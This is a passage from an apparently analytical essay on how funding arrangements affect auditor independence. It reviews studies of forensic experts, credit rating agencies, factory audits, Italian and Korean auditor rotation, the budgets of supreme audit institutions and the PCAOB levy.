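Forensic psychologists face a similar conflict when a prosecutor or defence lawyer hires them to assess an offender. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and two colleagues tested whether the hiring side affects the assessment. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same sex offenders' case files. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

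The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes how the experts attended a two-day workshop on the scoring methods, then returned weeks later for what they believed was paid work for a state agency. Each expert met a real lawyer who played one side or the other. The meeting lasted 15 minutes, according to RSOL Wisconsin's summary of the study, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013). The lawyer made mildly partisan remarks and hinted at more work if the consultation went well. The experts received $400 for the day.

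Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The difference averaged about three points on a 40-point checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires judgements such as whether a person is superficially charming. On the Static-99R, a more objective instrument for predicting reoffending, the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

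Some opposing experts' scores differed by much more than the average gap of three points. In three of the cases, more than a quarter of the possible pairs of prosecution and defence experts had scores over six points apart in the direction that favoured their employers. Measurement error alone would produce such a difference about 2% of the time. Even so, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and many experts showed no sign of bias. In one case, prosecution experts gave scores from about 12 to 35 and defence experts from about 17 to 34.

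Most of the experts were probably not lying. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) describes follow-up surveys in which experts knew about this kind of bias but often had a "blind spot" about their own. A fine for false reporting may not deter an auditor who is unconsciously biased, because she does not think her report is false. The bias was also strongest where scoring depended most on judgement, which is where backchecks are least useful.

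Because experts were randomly assigned, their partisanship could not be explained by lawyers picking people who already agreed with them, but such selection may still matter outside the experiment. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016), a survey of 206 forensic psychologists, found that those more strongly opposed to the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases. An organisation that chooses its own auditor can pick a sympathetic firm, and working for the organisation can then bias that firm further in its favour.

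The experiment does not show whether the prospect of future work or a feeling of loyalty moved the scores, because meeting the lawyer exposed every expert to both. It also compared only partisan employers, so it cannot show how far either group's scores differed from those a neutral employer would have received. The researchers thought real cases would produce more bias, since experts often work with a lawyer for weeks or months. But an expert in court also expects an opposing expert to attack a slanted assessment, and most auditors have no such opponent.

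A more recent German experiment included a neutral employer and had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge the credibility of an allegation in a criminal case. They told each participant that their employer was the court, the defence or the accessory prosecution, which represents the alleged victim. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, but participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the allegation more than those working for the accessory prosecution did. A structured method for weighing the evidence did not remove this difference.

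Participants in this study had weak incentives. They worked online for a voucher worth five or seven euros, or for course credit, so the lack of a difference in their ratings is weak evidence about professionals who depend on a client for their income. The researchers had also planned for at least 206 participants but could not find enough with the necessary knowledge. Otzipka and Volbert cite another experiment in which letters from the opposing sides produced no allegiance. Telling people who has hired them therefore does not always affect their conclusions, and the personal meeting and the hint of future work may have caused the effect in the American study.

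### Control of renewal and length of funding

These experiments changed who controlled an assessor's funding, not how long it was guaranteed. The Gujarat auditors had no long-term security, since a new lottery allocated the work each year and the scheme ended after two years. Their renewal was still at risk, but it depended on researchers who wanted accurate readings, and the auditors may have expected to lose their place in the second year if the backchecks exposed them. An assessor without secure funding can evidently become more honest if the people who decide on its next contract want accurate results.

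A direct test of contract length would have the audited party keep paying the auditor, and would randomly assign auditors to one-year or five-year contracts. Backchecks every year could then show whether the longer contracts made reports more accurate, and whether the benefit disappeared as renewal approached, as the renewal formula predicts. Duflo and colleagues suggested that assignments longer than a year might suit financial audits, but they were concerned with the cost of changing auditors rather than with protecting auditors from the client.

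Fixed terms alone did not prevent false reports in the ordinary Gujarat system. A firm in its third consecutive year at a plant could not work there the following year, so it had no immediate renewal to protect. But it still needed other plants to hire it, and a reputation for leniency could help. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged higher prices, so not every plant wanted a false report, but enough did to keep false reports common.

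## Statistical comparisons of payers and contract lengths

Researchers have compared what auditors in real markets report, based on whether they depend on the audited party for their fees and whether their contracts can be renewed. Nobody assigned these arrangements at random.

### When a rating agency began charging the companies it rated

A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely the issuer, the company that borrowed the money, is to repay. Investors once paid for these ratings. Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

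Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds more highly than S&P did. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers too. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. This reduced issuers' interest costs by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974.

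If bonds in general had become safer after 1974, Moody's ratings should have risen too, and the gap between the agencies would have remained. A change within S&P, such as a new rating method, is harder to rule out, but Jiang and colleagues offer some evidence against it. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the researchers expected the conflict of interest to be greatest. A new method would have produced this pattern only by coincidence.

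S&P may have been too strict while investors were paying, so higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Ratings can be checked against later defaults. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. If the agencies had raised these ratings because they had learned something reassuring about old clients, those clients should have defaulted less. Investors seem to have been sceptical of the ratings, because they demanded a discount on these companies' bonds.

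Mählmann's result suggests a risk in long relationships, but it does not necessarily apply to long guaranteed contracts. An agency that has rated a company for ten years may still fear losing its business next year. It is then both familiar with the company and subject to the financial worry that a guarantee would remove.

Charging investors doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020, draft) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings. Like issuers, they can benefit from a rating that is too high, because it lets them own a high-yielding bond while holding less capital against it.

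### Who pays for factory audits

Clothing, toy and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, illegal working hours, blocked fire exits and other breaches of their codes of conduct. The brand, the factory or an agent may pay for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

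Auditors reported about 8% fewer violations when the factory or an agent paid for the audit (5.9 per audit instead of 6.5). The difference ranged from 6% to 9% across different subsets of the audits. The researchers compared audits of the same factory under different payers, so the result cannot simply mean that well-run factories were more likely to pay. They also controlled for the number of earlier audits, the size and training of the audit team, and whether the factory knew the auditors were coming.

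This comes close to isolating the effect of who paid, but differences between brands could still explain the result, because the brand nearly always decided who would pay. A brand that cares strongly about working conditions might pay for audits itself and insist on strict ones. A factory that supplied two brands would then get a stricter audit from the one that paid, even if payment had no effect on the auditors. Short and colleagues adjusted for each brand's home country and for whether auditors had taken a brand's own training, but not for each individual brand. They heard in interviews that brands did not decide who would pay based on a factory's record, but they could not rule out that other differences mattered, and they called for randomised experiments.

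Even if payment caused the whole 8% difference, the effect is small compared with the fall in false reporting in Gujarat. The two studies measure different things, but the factories also had less power over their auditors than the Gujarat plants did. A brand usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid the bill could not easily hire a more lenient auditor. This fits the idea that an auditor's independence depends less on who supplies the money than on who can withhold it.

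Familiarity had a smaller effect. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations. Short and colleagues could not tell whether returning auditors had become friendly with the managers or had got used to looking for the same problems. Either way, the result supports rotating individual auditors.

### Why it is hard to measure the quality of a company audit

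Nobody routinely repeats the audit of a company's accounts the way the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly and have to rely on substitute measures (Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013, *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*).

The most common substitute uses accruals, the part of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash. A company may count a sale as income when it ships the goods, although the customer may pay months later or not at all. Managers can raise reported profit by making optimistic assumptions about accruals, and a good auditor should stop them.

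Researchers therefore look for accruals that seem unusually high or low. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, start with working capital, which is roughly what customers owe the company plus its stock, minus what it owes its suppliers. They assume that working capital should grow in line with sales:

abnormal accruals = W − (W₀/S₀) × S

Here W is this year's working capital, excluding cash, S is this year's sales, and W₀ and S₀ are last year's figures. Suppose a company had sales of €100 million and working capital of €20 million last year. If its sales rise to €110 million, its working capital should rise to €22 million. If it reports €25 million, its abnormal accruals are €3 million, or 2.7% of sales.

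The extra €3 million might be inflated profit, or it might mean that a large customer paid late or that the company built up stock for a big order. Even if managers did manipulate the figure, the measure describes the accounts rather than the audit. An honest company with a careless auditor can have normal accruals.

Researchers also disagree about which accruals are a bad sign. Cameran and colleagues treat lower accruals as better, on the theory that good auditors make companies report cautiously. But a company that understates its profit misleads investors too, so Bae and colleagues also look at the size of unusual accruals in either direction. They add other indirect measures of audit quality, such as the hours auditors work and how often they give a critical opinion. These measures have problems too, since an auditor can, for example, work long hours and still hide what it finds.

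### Italian auditors with and without a renewal ahead

Italy introduced compulsory rotation of audit firms in 1975 and extended it to all listed companies by the mid-1980s. A company appointed an audit firm for three years, could reappoint it twice, and had to change firms after nine years. An auditor in its first or second term could therefore lose the next contract by displeasing the company. An auditor in its third term could not be reappointed, so under the renewal formula its expected loss from an honest report was zero, at least for that client.

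Cameran and colleagues tested whether auditors became stricter in the third term. Their sample had 1,184 yearly observations of 171 non-financial companies on the Milan stock exchange between 1985 and 2004, all of which used one of the big international audit firms. The adjusted figures in the table compare each company with itself and allow for its cash flow, profitability, growth and other characteristics.

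| Auditor's term | Average abnormal accruals, as a share of sales | Adjusted difference from the first term |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 1.1% | – |
| Years 4 to 6 | 0.3% | 0.4 percentage points lower (not statistically significant) |
| Years 7 to 9 | −0.5% | 1.2 percentage points lower |

For a company with the sample's median sales of €172 million, the 1.2-point difference equals about €2 million. In the third term, companies also recognised losses more promptly, and their share prices moved more than twice as strongly with reported earnings as in the first term, which suggests that investors trusted the accounts more. Cameran and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version of the study they published in 2016.

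Auditors may also do better work in later years because they have learned how the company operates. Cameran and different co-authors proposed this explanation in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* They found that new Italian auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year, which suggests that getting to know a client takes extra work. Earnings quality was lower in the first three years than later, and they concluded that the Italian evidence did not support compulsory rotation. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2009) had earlier found in *Auditor tenure and auditor change* that quality tended to improve over time, and also saw this as evidence against rotation.

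The fees in the study of new auditors closely match DeAngelo's account of low balling. New auditors charged 16% less than normal at first, despite the extra hours, and later charged enough to more than recover the discount. Italian auditors in their early years therefore had a future surplus to protect.

Most of the improvement should come early if auditors improved only by learning, but after the sixth year if they improved because they no longer feared losing the client. The adjusted figures favour the second explanation, since accruals fell by about 0.4 points between the first and second terms and by a further 0.8 between the second and third. But this evidence is weak, because without the adjustments the second and third terms do not differ significantly on the main measure. Cameran and colleagues also found that the data fitted a steady improvement with each year of service, which gradual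 learning would produce.

The Italian regulator suspended individual audit partners when it suspected that they had not applied auditing standards properly, and 58% of the suspensions were of auditors in their first three-year term. The cause is again unclear. New auditors might be more likely to break the standards because they want to keep the client or because they do not yet understand its business.

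Auditors in their last term also knew that a competitor would soon take over and might discover their mistakes, which Cameran and colleagues gave as one reason to expect better work. This makes the finding harder to apply to guaranteed funding, because a successor's scrutiny works somewhat like a backcheck. A body with a long guarantee and no successor would not fear losing its funding, but it would not face that scrutiny either.

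The choice of companies may also have affected the result. The researchers left out 173 observations in which a company voluntarily changed its auditor, although these may include the clearest cases of companies punishing auditors. Most of the remaining companies kept their auditors for the full nine years. Auditors who last that long may be unusually willing to please a client while renewal is pending. If so, the gap between early and late terms would be smaller among auditors in general.

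The study also cannot show whether auditors became more lenient as each renewal approached, as the formula predicts, because it groups the years into three-year terms, which puts year three, just before the first renewal decision, together with year one. Comparing individual years could test the prediction, but with 171 companies the result might be unclear.

Bocconi University, summarising research on auditors' fees and working hours in Italy, reports that outgoing auditors charged more in their final year but did not do poorer work. This somewhat eases the worry that auditors with no renewal ahead will stop working hard. However, unlike a body with a single funder, these auditors still had other clients to lose.

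A guarantee may also make less difference where auditors face a higher risk of lawsuits. If investors are more likely to sue, auditors may already be less willing to please a client to win a renewal. On an index of litigation risk for auditors, Italy scores 6.22 and the United States 15.

In 2006 Italy replaced the three renewable terms with a single nine-year term. If auditors had been lenient in the early years because they feared losing the client, this reform should have made them stricter from the start. Cameran and colleagues thought it a step in the right direction, but they ended their data in 2004 to avoid the change to international accounting standards, which affected the figures they were measuring. Italy also began requiring individual audit partners to rotate in 2006, according to the European Accounting Association's *Empirical evidence*. A simple comparison of audits before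 and after the reform would therefore mix the effects of guaranteed terms, new accounting standards and partner rotation.

### When the Korean regulator picks the auditor

South Korea has several times changed who chooses a company's auditor. Until 1984 the country's institute of accountants assigned auditors to companies. Critics thought this gave auditors no reason to improve, so Korea let companies choose. Critics then blamed poor audits on unrestrained competition for clients. In 1991 the regulator began designating auditors for companies it considered risky, such as those with heavy debts or a record of breaking securities law.

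A company could hardly predict which auditor it would get. The regulator ranked audit firms mainly by size, ranked companies by their assets, and paired them in order. Yet Bae and colleagues found no consistent evidence that designating auditors improved audits. Designated companies had larger unusual accruals, and their auditors worked fewer hours and were not significantly more likely to give critical opinions.

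An earlier study by Kim and Yi (2009) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared companies with a designated auditor to companies that had never had one, and found lower accruals under designation. Bae and colleagues reproduced this result, but it changed when they added the first group's accounts from years without designation. They concluded that Kim and Yi's result probably reflected lasting differences between the two groups.

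Comparing a company with itself does not fully solve the problem of selection. If the regulator steps in when a company gets into trouble, its accounts are likely to look unusual in those years whoever audits them, which could hide a real improvement in the audit. Bae and colleagues argue that selection should instead have made a benefit easier to find, because these companies had the strongest reasons to put pressure on their auditors.

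Designated auditors may also have wanted to please the company. Designation typically lasted one or two years, after which the company could choose its own auditor. Companies replaced 47% of designated auditors at that point, compared with 15% of freely chosen auditors in an ordinary year, so more than half of designated auditors kept the client. If designation lasted more than three years, the regulator had to appoint a different firm, so an auditor who foresaw this had less reason to please the company. But the results were similar in these longer cases.

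After an accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, Korea introduced a broader rule, which took effect in 2019. A listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row must accept one designated by the authorities for the next three. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment* reports that the average audit fee for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million won in 2021, and that companies complained about the cost.

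The new rule cannot explain all of this increase, because the average includes companies that still chose their own auditors. Korea also introduced standard audit hours and compulsory audits of companies' internal accounting controls as part of the same reforms. Either could have raised fees across the market.

The broader rule reduces selection bias, since companies enter designation because six years have passed, not because the regulator considers them risky. But studies still disagree about its effect on quality. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that designation was associated with better reporting, which they judged mainly by how much companies smooth their profits between good and bad years. The effect varied with the auditor's characteristics.

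*주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, a Korean-language paper, compares designated companies with companies that chose their own auditors and also reports a significant improvement. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed after the rule began, so a reform that affected both groups equally would not produce a difference. However, designation also brought higher fees and longer audits, so auditors may have improved because they did more work, not because they felt freer to criticise.

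By contrast, *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, a study of the rule's first three years, found that audit quality fell on average at designated companies. Quality improved only where the previous auditor had served for a long time, particularly six years or more. One possible reason is that designation forces a company to change auditors. This may lower quality at first, while the new auditor learns about the company, but it also ends any overly close relationship with the old auditor. The benefit of ending that relationship might outweigh the initial loss of quality only where the relationship had lasted for years.

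The Korean Accounting Association, working for the financial regulator, found no clear improvement in audit quality from the whole package of reforms, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Dimmed Accounting Reform] ①*. The association also found no difference in quality between companies that had chosen their own auditors for six years and those that had done so for nine. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that it therefore suggested letting companies choose for nine years before designation. This finding doesn't support the idea that independence keeps eroding the longer a company controls the appointment. But the damage could occur within the first six years, or the available measures could be too crude to detect it.

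## Public auditors that depend on an annual budget vote

Supreme audit institutions funded by annual appropriations must ask their only funder for money every year. Their international organisation, INTOSAI, has tried since 1977 to limit how governments use their power over audit budgets.

### What the Lima and Mexico declarations require

INTOSAI's *Declarations of Lima and Mexico* (2013) reprints two statements of principle that its members adopted in 1977 and 2007. Under the Lima Declaration, an audit institution should have enough money to do its job and, if necessary, be able to apply for it directly to the public body that decides the national budget. The institution should also be free to decide how to spend the money it receives under its own budget heading.

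The Mexico Declaration puts the legislature in charge of these resources instead of the executive, but neither declaration asks for a budget that lasts longer than a year. The Mexico Declaration calls for "necessary and reasonable" resources but gives no method for calculating them. Neither text limits how much a legislature may cut or how soon a cut may take effect. The Mexico Declaration gives more protection to the heads of audit institutions, whose long, fixed terms should let them work "without fear of retaliation", though a head with a seven-year term may still face seven annual budget votes.

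A legislature could therefore punish its auditor without clearly breaking either declaration. Suppose an audit institution with a budget of $50 million reports in March that the government overpaid for a hospital. In November parliament cuts the institution's budget for the following year to $40 million. The institution may appeal on the grounds that this is too little for its work, but only to the parliament that made the cut, which can reply that the amount is reasonable.

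The Lima Declaration also says that a supreme court should protect audit institutions against interference. This might help if a minister illegally withheld money that parliament had voted. A court seems less likely to overturn a lawful vote for a smaller budget, unless the constitution set a minimum.

Governments have endorsed these principles only loosely. In 2011 the United Nations General Assembly encouraged its members to apply both declarations "in a manner consistent with their national institutional structures", which leaves each country a lot of discretion.

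### How audit institutions get their money

The fullest figures come from the *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023* (2023) by IDI, INTOSAI's development arm. For the report, 166 supreme audit institutions (SAIs) answered a questionnaire of 170 main questions. IDI repeats the survey every three years and planned to launch the next one in 2026 (*Independent SAIs Work Stream Operational Plan 2026*, 2025).

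Most countries do not follow the Mexico Declaration's rule about the executive. Only 20% of institutions submit their budgets directly to the legislature. Another 74% submit them first to the finance ministry, which determines the amount before the legislature sees it. The ministry therefore often decides the budget of a body that audits the ministry's work. Direct submission is most common in INTOSAI's European region, but even there only 36% of institutions do it.

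Many institutions also lack full control over their money once they have it. Only 41% can manage their approved budgets entirely as they choose, and only 53% can in high-income countries. Control over staffing is similarly limited. In 2021, the World Bank found that only 22 of the 118 countries it assessed fully met its criteria for letting the institution control its own staffing, according to the OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions*.

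In IDI's survey, 73 institutions, or 44%, said that the executive had interfered in their budget process. This could mean cutting a proposed budget, holding back payments or releasing funds late. In an invented example of how these can combine, an audit institution asks for $50 million, and the finance ministry cuts the request to $40 million, which parliament approves. The ministry releases $30 million by September and the other $10 million in mid-December, too late to hire anyone or begin new audits. The institution must return any unspent money at the end of the year, so it can carry out only $30 million worth of work from its official budget of $40 million.

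A five-year settlement could stop the ministry from reducing the request every year. To prevent late payment, the law would also have to require the money to be released automatically on fixed dates.

Institutions reported interference in their budgets far more often than other kinds of interference, as the table shows.

| What institutions reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The executive interfered in the budget process | 44% |
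| Severe obstruction in submitting audit reports | 16% |
| Severe interference in choosing what to audit | 15% |
| No freedom to publish audit reports | 14% |
| Undue interference by the executive against the institution's head | 10% |

The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the two figures have different thresholds for what counts as interference. A single late payment might count as interference in the budget process, while interference in choosing audits counted in the table only if it was severe. The OECD describes the budget figure as "major interference" in at least 40% of institutions, a stronger claim than IDI's wording supports.

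Still, the difference makes sense. A minister who cuts a budget can say that money is short, which is often true, but forbidding an audit or blocking a report has to be done openly and is hard to explain as anything other than interference. Only 53% of institutions in the survey said they had enough money, and some of the others presumably work for governments that cannot afford more.

It is also unclear whether the problem is getting worse. IDI's summary describes interference in budget execution as rising, but its detailed figures show the same 44% in 2020 and 2023. IDI separately scores institutions out of 100 on each of the Mexico Declaration's eight principles, and the average score for financial and administrative autonomy fell four points to 62. That score also reflects matters such as control over the office's administration, so it can fall without an increase in budget interference.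 IDI's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2020* (2020) noted that this principle had historically scored lowest of the eight.

### Who answered the questions

The institutions completed the survey themselves, so the 44% reflects their view of what happened. An institution's head who wants a larger budget has a reason to describe an ordinary cut as interference, which would make the figure too high. The figure could also be too low, since heads who owe their jobs to the president have a reason not to report interference, and the percentage doesn't show which bias is larger.

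The survey may miss some of the worst cases. IDI compared it with the complaints it had received about threats to institutions' heads, and suggested that any differences might partly reflect changes of leadership that led institutions not to respond. If a government replaces a critical auditor with a loyal one, the new head may ignore the questionnaire or report no problems.

The share of Pacific institutions with a right to appeal to a supreme court or similar body against executive interference fell from 56% to 39% between the surveys, while the worldwide share rose from 39% to 43%. IDI warned that the Pacific decline might partly reflect a different group of respondents.

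Civil society researchers lead the Open Budget Survey in each country, with peer and government reviewers, according to the IMF's *Making Budgets Work in a Turbulent Time* (2024). They do not depend on the audit institution's budget, so they have less reason than the institution does to exaggerate its difficulties.

The International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey 2023* found that 65% of 125 countries published their audit report on time. Among the 115 countries assessed in both 2017 and 2023, the number doing so fell by two, although more published most other budget documents. This broadly agrees with IDI's finding that institutions published an average of 69% of their audit reports, down from 77% in 2020. But these figures don't show why a report is missing. The cause could be political pressure, a shortage of staff or a law that keeps audits secret.

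The survey also gives each country an oversight score, and Ukraine scored 85 out of 100 in the International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey Ukraine 2025* (2025). The score covers the legislature as well as the national audit office, so a high score does not show that the audit office's funding is secure. The 2025 edition covers only 82 countries, so a change in the worldwide average since 2023 could simply reflect which countries dropped out.

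### Why secure budgets and good government go together

Audit institutions generally have more financial autonomy in countries that are richer and more open about their budgets. IDI also compared its results with scores for horizontal accountability, which is the ability of state institutions to question the government, demand information from it and punish misconduct. Almost 75% of audit institutions in countries with high scores fully controlled the running of their own offices, compared with half in countries with low scores. Interference in budgets was more common in fragile states and small island states.

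Protecting an auditor's budget may produce better government if the auditor uses the money to expose waste and corruption. But good government may instead lead to the protection, because a government that respects limits on its power is less likely to interfere with its auditor. Wealth could also explain both, because a rich country can more easily afford a well-staffed audit office, a professional civil service and a functioning court system, even if none of them improves the others.

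Some of the relationships come partly from how IDI measured them. Institutions that said they had enough money averaged 0.74 out of 1 on financial and administrative autonomy, while those that said they didn't averaged 0.49. The same respondents answered the questions about resources and autonomy, so an official who has just lost an argument with the finance ministry may answer all of them negatively.

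After its 2020 survey, IDI tried to separate these explanations by testing whether institutions' independence and performance had linear relationships with wider conditions such as democracy and civil liberties. Its analysts found that the nature of the data and the sample size made it difficult to establish strong, direct causes. They suggested this may be because an institution's legal powers, organisation and professional skills affect one another, so no single outside condition has a measurable effect of its own.

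The share of institutions reporting budget interference remained stable at 44% in the three years after 2020, although IDI describes a worldwide decline in horizontal accountability over the ten years before its report. This makes it less likely that weaker accountability quickly leads to more budget interference, since the share would then probably have risen. However, the effect might take longer than three years to appear, or the survey might be too crude to detect it.

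A stronger test would be to follow countries that moved from yearly to multi-year budgets for their auditors, and compare them with similar countries that did not. Researchers would need to assess the audit reports as well as the funding. They could, for example, ask outside experts to re-examine a sample of audits and record which serious problems the published versions omitted. If multi-year funding protects auditors, omissions should fall after the change, then perhaps rise again as each multi-year budget nears its end.

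### Laws and unwritten rules

A law that guarantees an auditor's budget is only useful if the government obeys it. The OECD and IDI therefore began a joint project in 2023 on informal influences, such as political custom, personal relationships and an institution's reputation. In a survey of 50 audit institutions, 57% of the responses about what undermined independence concerned legal factors and 43% informal ones. Of the responses about what strengthened independence, 58% concerned informal factors and 42% legal ones.

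The result suggests that an audit institution, which has no other clients to rely on, can protect itself by winning supporters. If newspapers, opposition members and voters trust its work, a government that cuts its budget may suffer politically. This would make retaliation less likely without changing how long the funding lasts.

Reputation is an uncertain form of protection. An audit institution needs money to do the work that earns public trust, so a government can weaken it by cutting its budget before it has many supporters. Public support may also be weakest when the institution criticises a popular policy. The OECD acknowledges that the survey relies mainly on attitudes and perceptions, and that individual viewpoints and national conditions influence the findings. The survey therefore does not show that reputation protects budgets better than law does.

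### Is the yearly vote legitimate democratic control?

Parliament has a good reason to want a yearly vote, because audit institutions spend public money and voters did not elect the people who run them. A parliament that gives an auditor $50 million cannot spend that money on hospitals. Even the Lima Declaration says that an audit institution cannot be absolutely independent, because it is part of the state.

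A yearly vote also lets parliament respond when needs change. During the Covid-19 pandemic and its aftermath, 87% of the institutions in IDI's survey audited emergency funds. Parliament could not have allowed for these audits in a budget fixed in 2018. High inflation would also make a guaranteed sum buy fewer audits each year.

Many audit institutions are not very accountable themselves. Only 57% submit their own financial statements to an outside auditor, and 46% publish the auditor's opinion. Only 52% report each year on whether they have met their strategic objectives. A parliament that gave long-term funding to institutions that do not report this would have little basis for judging whether they used the money well.

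The *SAI independence checklist*, guidance from the association of Pacific audit institutions (PASAI), sensibly proposes that an institution that wants more financial independence should be willing in return to account fully for the money it receives. A legislature might, for example, require an outside audit, published results and an annual hearing before it agreed to a budget lasting more than one year.

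The democratic argument is much weaker where the finance ministry effectively decides the budget. IDI concluded that the legislature had only a limited role in ensuring adequate resources in the 74% of cases where the ministry determines the budget first. If the executive then withholds money that parliament has approved, it overrides the elected body that is supposed to control public spending. Supporters of parliamentary control over the auditor's budget therefore have a reason to oppose such withholding, whatever they think of long-term funding.

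Parliament's claim to a yearly vote also depends on who provides the money. Suppose a ferry company pays a compulsory charge that funds its entire inspectorate, but the inspectorate may not spend the money until parliament votes on its budget each year. If parliament cuts the budget and the charge falls, taxpayers save nothing, while the company gets a smaller bill and fewer inspections. The company therefore has reason to lobby for a cut before every vote. Parliament still has an interest in preventing the inspectorate from overcharging, but a tribunal that reviewed the charge every five years could do that.

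The case for a yearly vote is strongest where parliament actually sets the budget, the money comes from taxpayers, and the auditor has performed badly. Even then, parliament can question the auditor's head or order an independent review before cutting the budget. A cut is a crude response to poor work because it also stops good audits. But if parliament could never reduce the budget, a badly run auditor might ignore parliament's questions and any reviews it ordered.

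Parliament could keep its power to cut the audit institution's budget but make that power harder to use in retaliation, for example by setting the budget two years ahead instead of one. In the renewal model, this would reduce the expected loss from an adverse report by 10%, or by 28% if parliament's anger fades. The benefit is modest, but parliament would give up very little control.

### What published cases leave out

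Audit institutions can report threats to their independence through IDI's rapid advocacy mechanism. According to the OECD, IDI opened 18 cases between 2018 and 2025 and issued four reports and seven statements of concern. Those cases cover every kind of threat, whereas 73 institutions reported budget interference in the 2023 survey alone. Formal cases evidently reflect only a small part of the threats institutions face.

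IDI says that reported cases rose from three in 2020 to seven or eight a year between 2021 and 2023, and takes this as a sign that interference was increasing. Seven or eight a year would come to more than 18 cases in three years, so the count presumably included complaints that never became formal cases. Reports may also have increased because more institutions learned that they could ask for help.

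Budget cuts that attract attention are more likely than ordinary cuts to involve retaliation, so published cases can overstate how common retaliation is. Suppose that governments cut the budgets of 40 audit institutions in one year, 10 as punishment for critical reports and 30 as part of general savings. If journalists write about all 10 punitive cuts but only two of the ordinary ones, 10 of the 12 published cases (83%) involve retaliation, compared with 25% of all the cuts.

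The timing of a budget cut can be misleading, because audit institutions criticise governments often. If an institution publishes a critical report every month, any cut will come within a few weeks of one. A reader who sees both may assume that the report caused the cut.

Evidence that a government cut an auditor's budget in retaliation for a report is stronger when it shows what the government planned before the report appeared and how it treated similar bodies. If every public body lost 10% of its budget, a 10% cut for the auditor is weak evidence of retaliation. A 40% cut for the auditor alone would be stronger evidence, though the auditor might have finished an expensive project or performed unusually badly. Private messages that mention the report would be much stronger still, but officials rarely have a reason to release them.

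Published cases of retaliation also exclude criticism that auditors withheld out of fear. Suppose that 100 institutions each discover a serious scandal. Sixty soften their findings to protect their budgets, 40 publish in full, and governments punish ten of those 40. A historian can find at most ten cases of retaliation, although fear affected 60 other reports. If governments become more threatening, so that 95 institutions soften their findings and only five publish in full, there can be at most five cases. The record then seems to improve because fewer institutions dare to publish.

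## Regulators and auditors funded by industry charges

An overseer funded by a levy can avoid the yearly budget vote that most public auditors face. In 2002, the US Congress created such a levy for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, must still approve the board's budget every year.

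### Why Congress replaced voluntary contributions

Since 1973 the SEC has generally required listed companies to follow accounting rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body. Before 2002 the FASB had to seek contributions from accounting firms and the companies that followed its rules. According to the Senate Banking Committee's report on the Senate's bill, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), witnesses overwhelmingly agreed that both the FASB and the new audit board needed guaranteed funding. Several said earlier attempts to oversee auditors had run into trouble when contributors withheld money.

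A company that contributes to a rule-making body might hope to gain access to its process. In February 2001 the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a London-based body developing international accounting rules, asked the chairman of Enron, the energy company whose collapse helped prompt the law, for $100,000 a year for five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Plan Sought to Shift Blame* quotes an e-mail about the request from David Duncan, the partner in charge of Enron's account at its audit firm, Andersen. Duncan told colleagues that Enron's chief accounting officer was inclined to pay, but wanted to know whether such commitments would "add any formal or informal access to this process".

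The e-mail is good evidence of what Enron wanted, but it does not show that Enron got anything. Senator Carl Levin said that Enron appeared to have pledged the money and never paid it. The IASB had also asked other companies for money, and such requests were common. The e-mail concerned the IASB, not the FASB, and the Senate committee did not mention it when explaining why the FASB needed secure funding. The e-mail illustrates the danger that worried Congress, but there is no evidence that it caused the change in the law.

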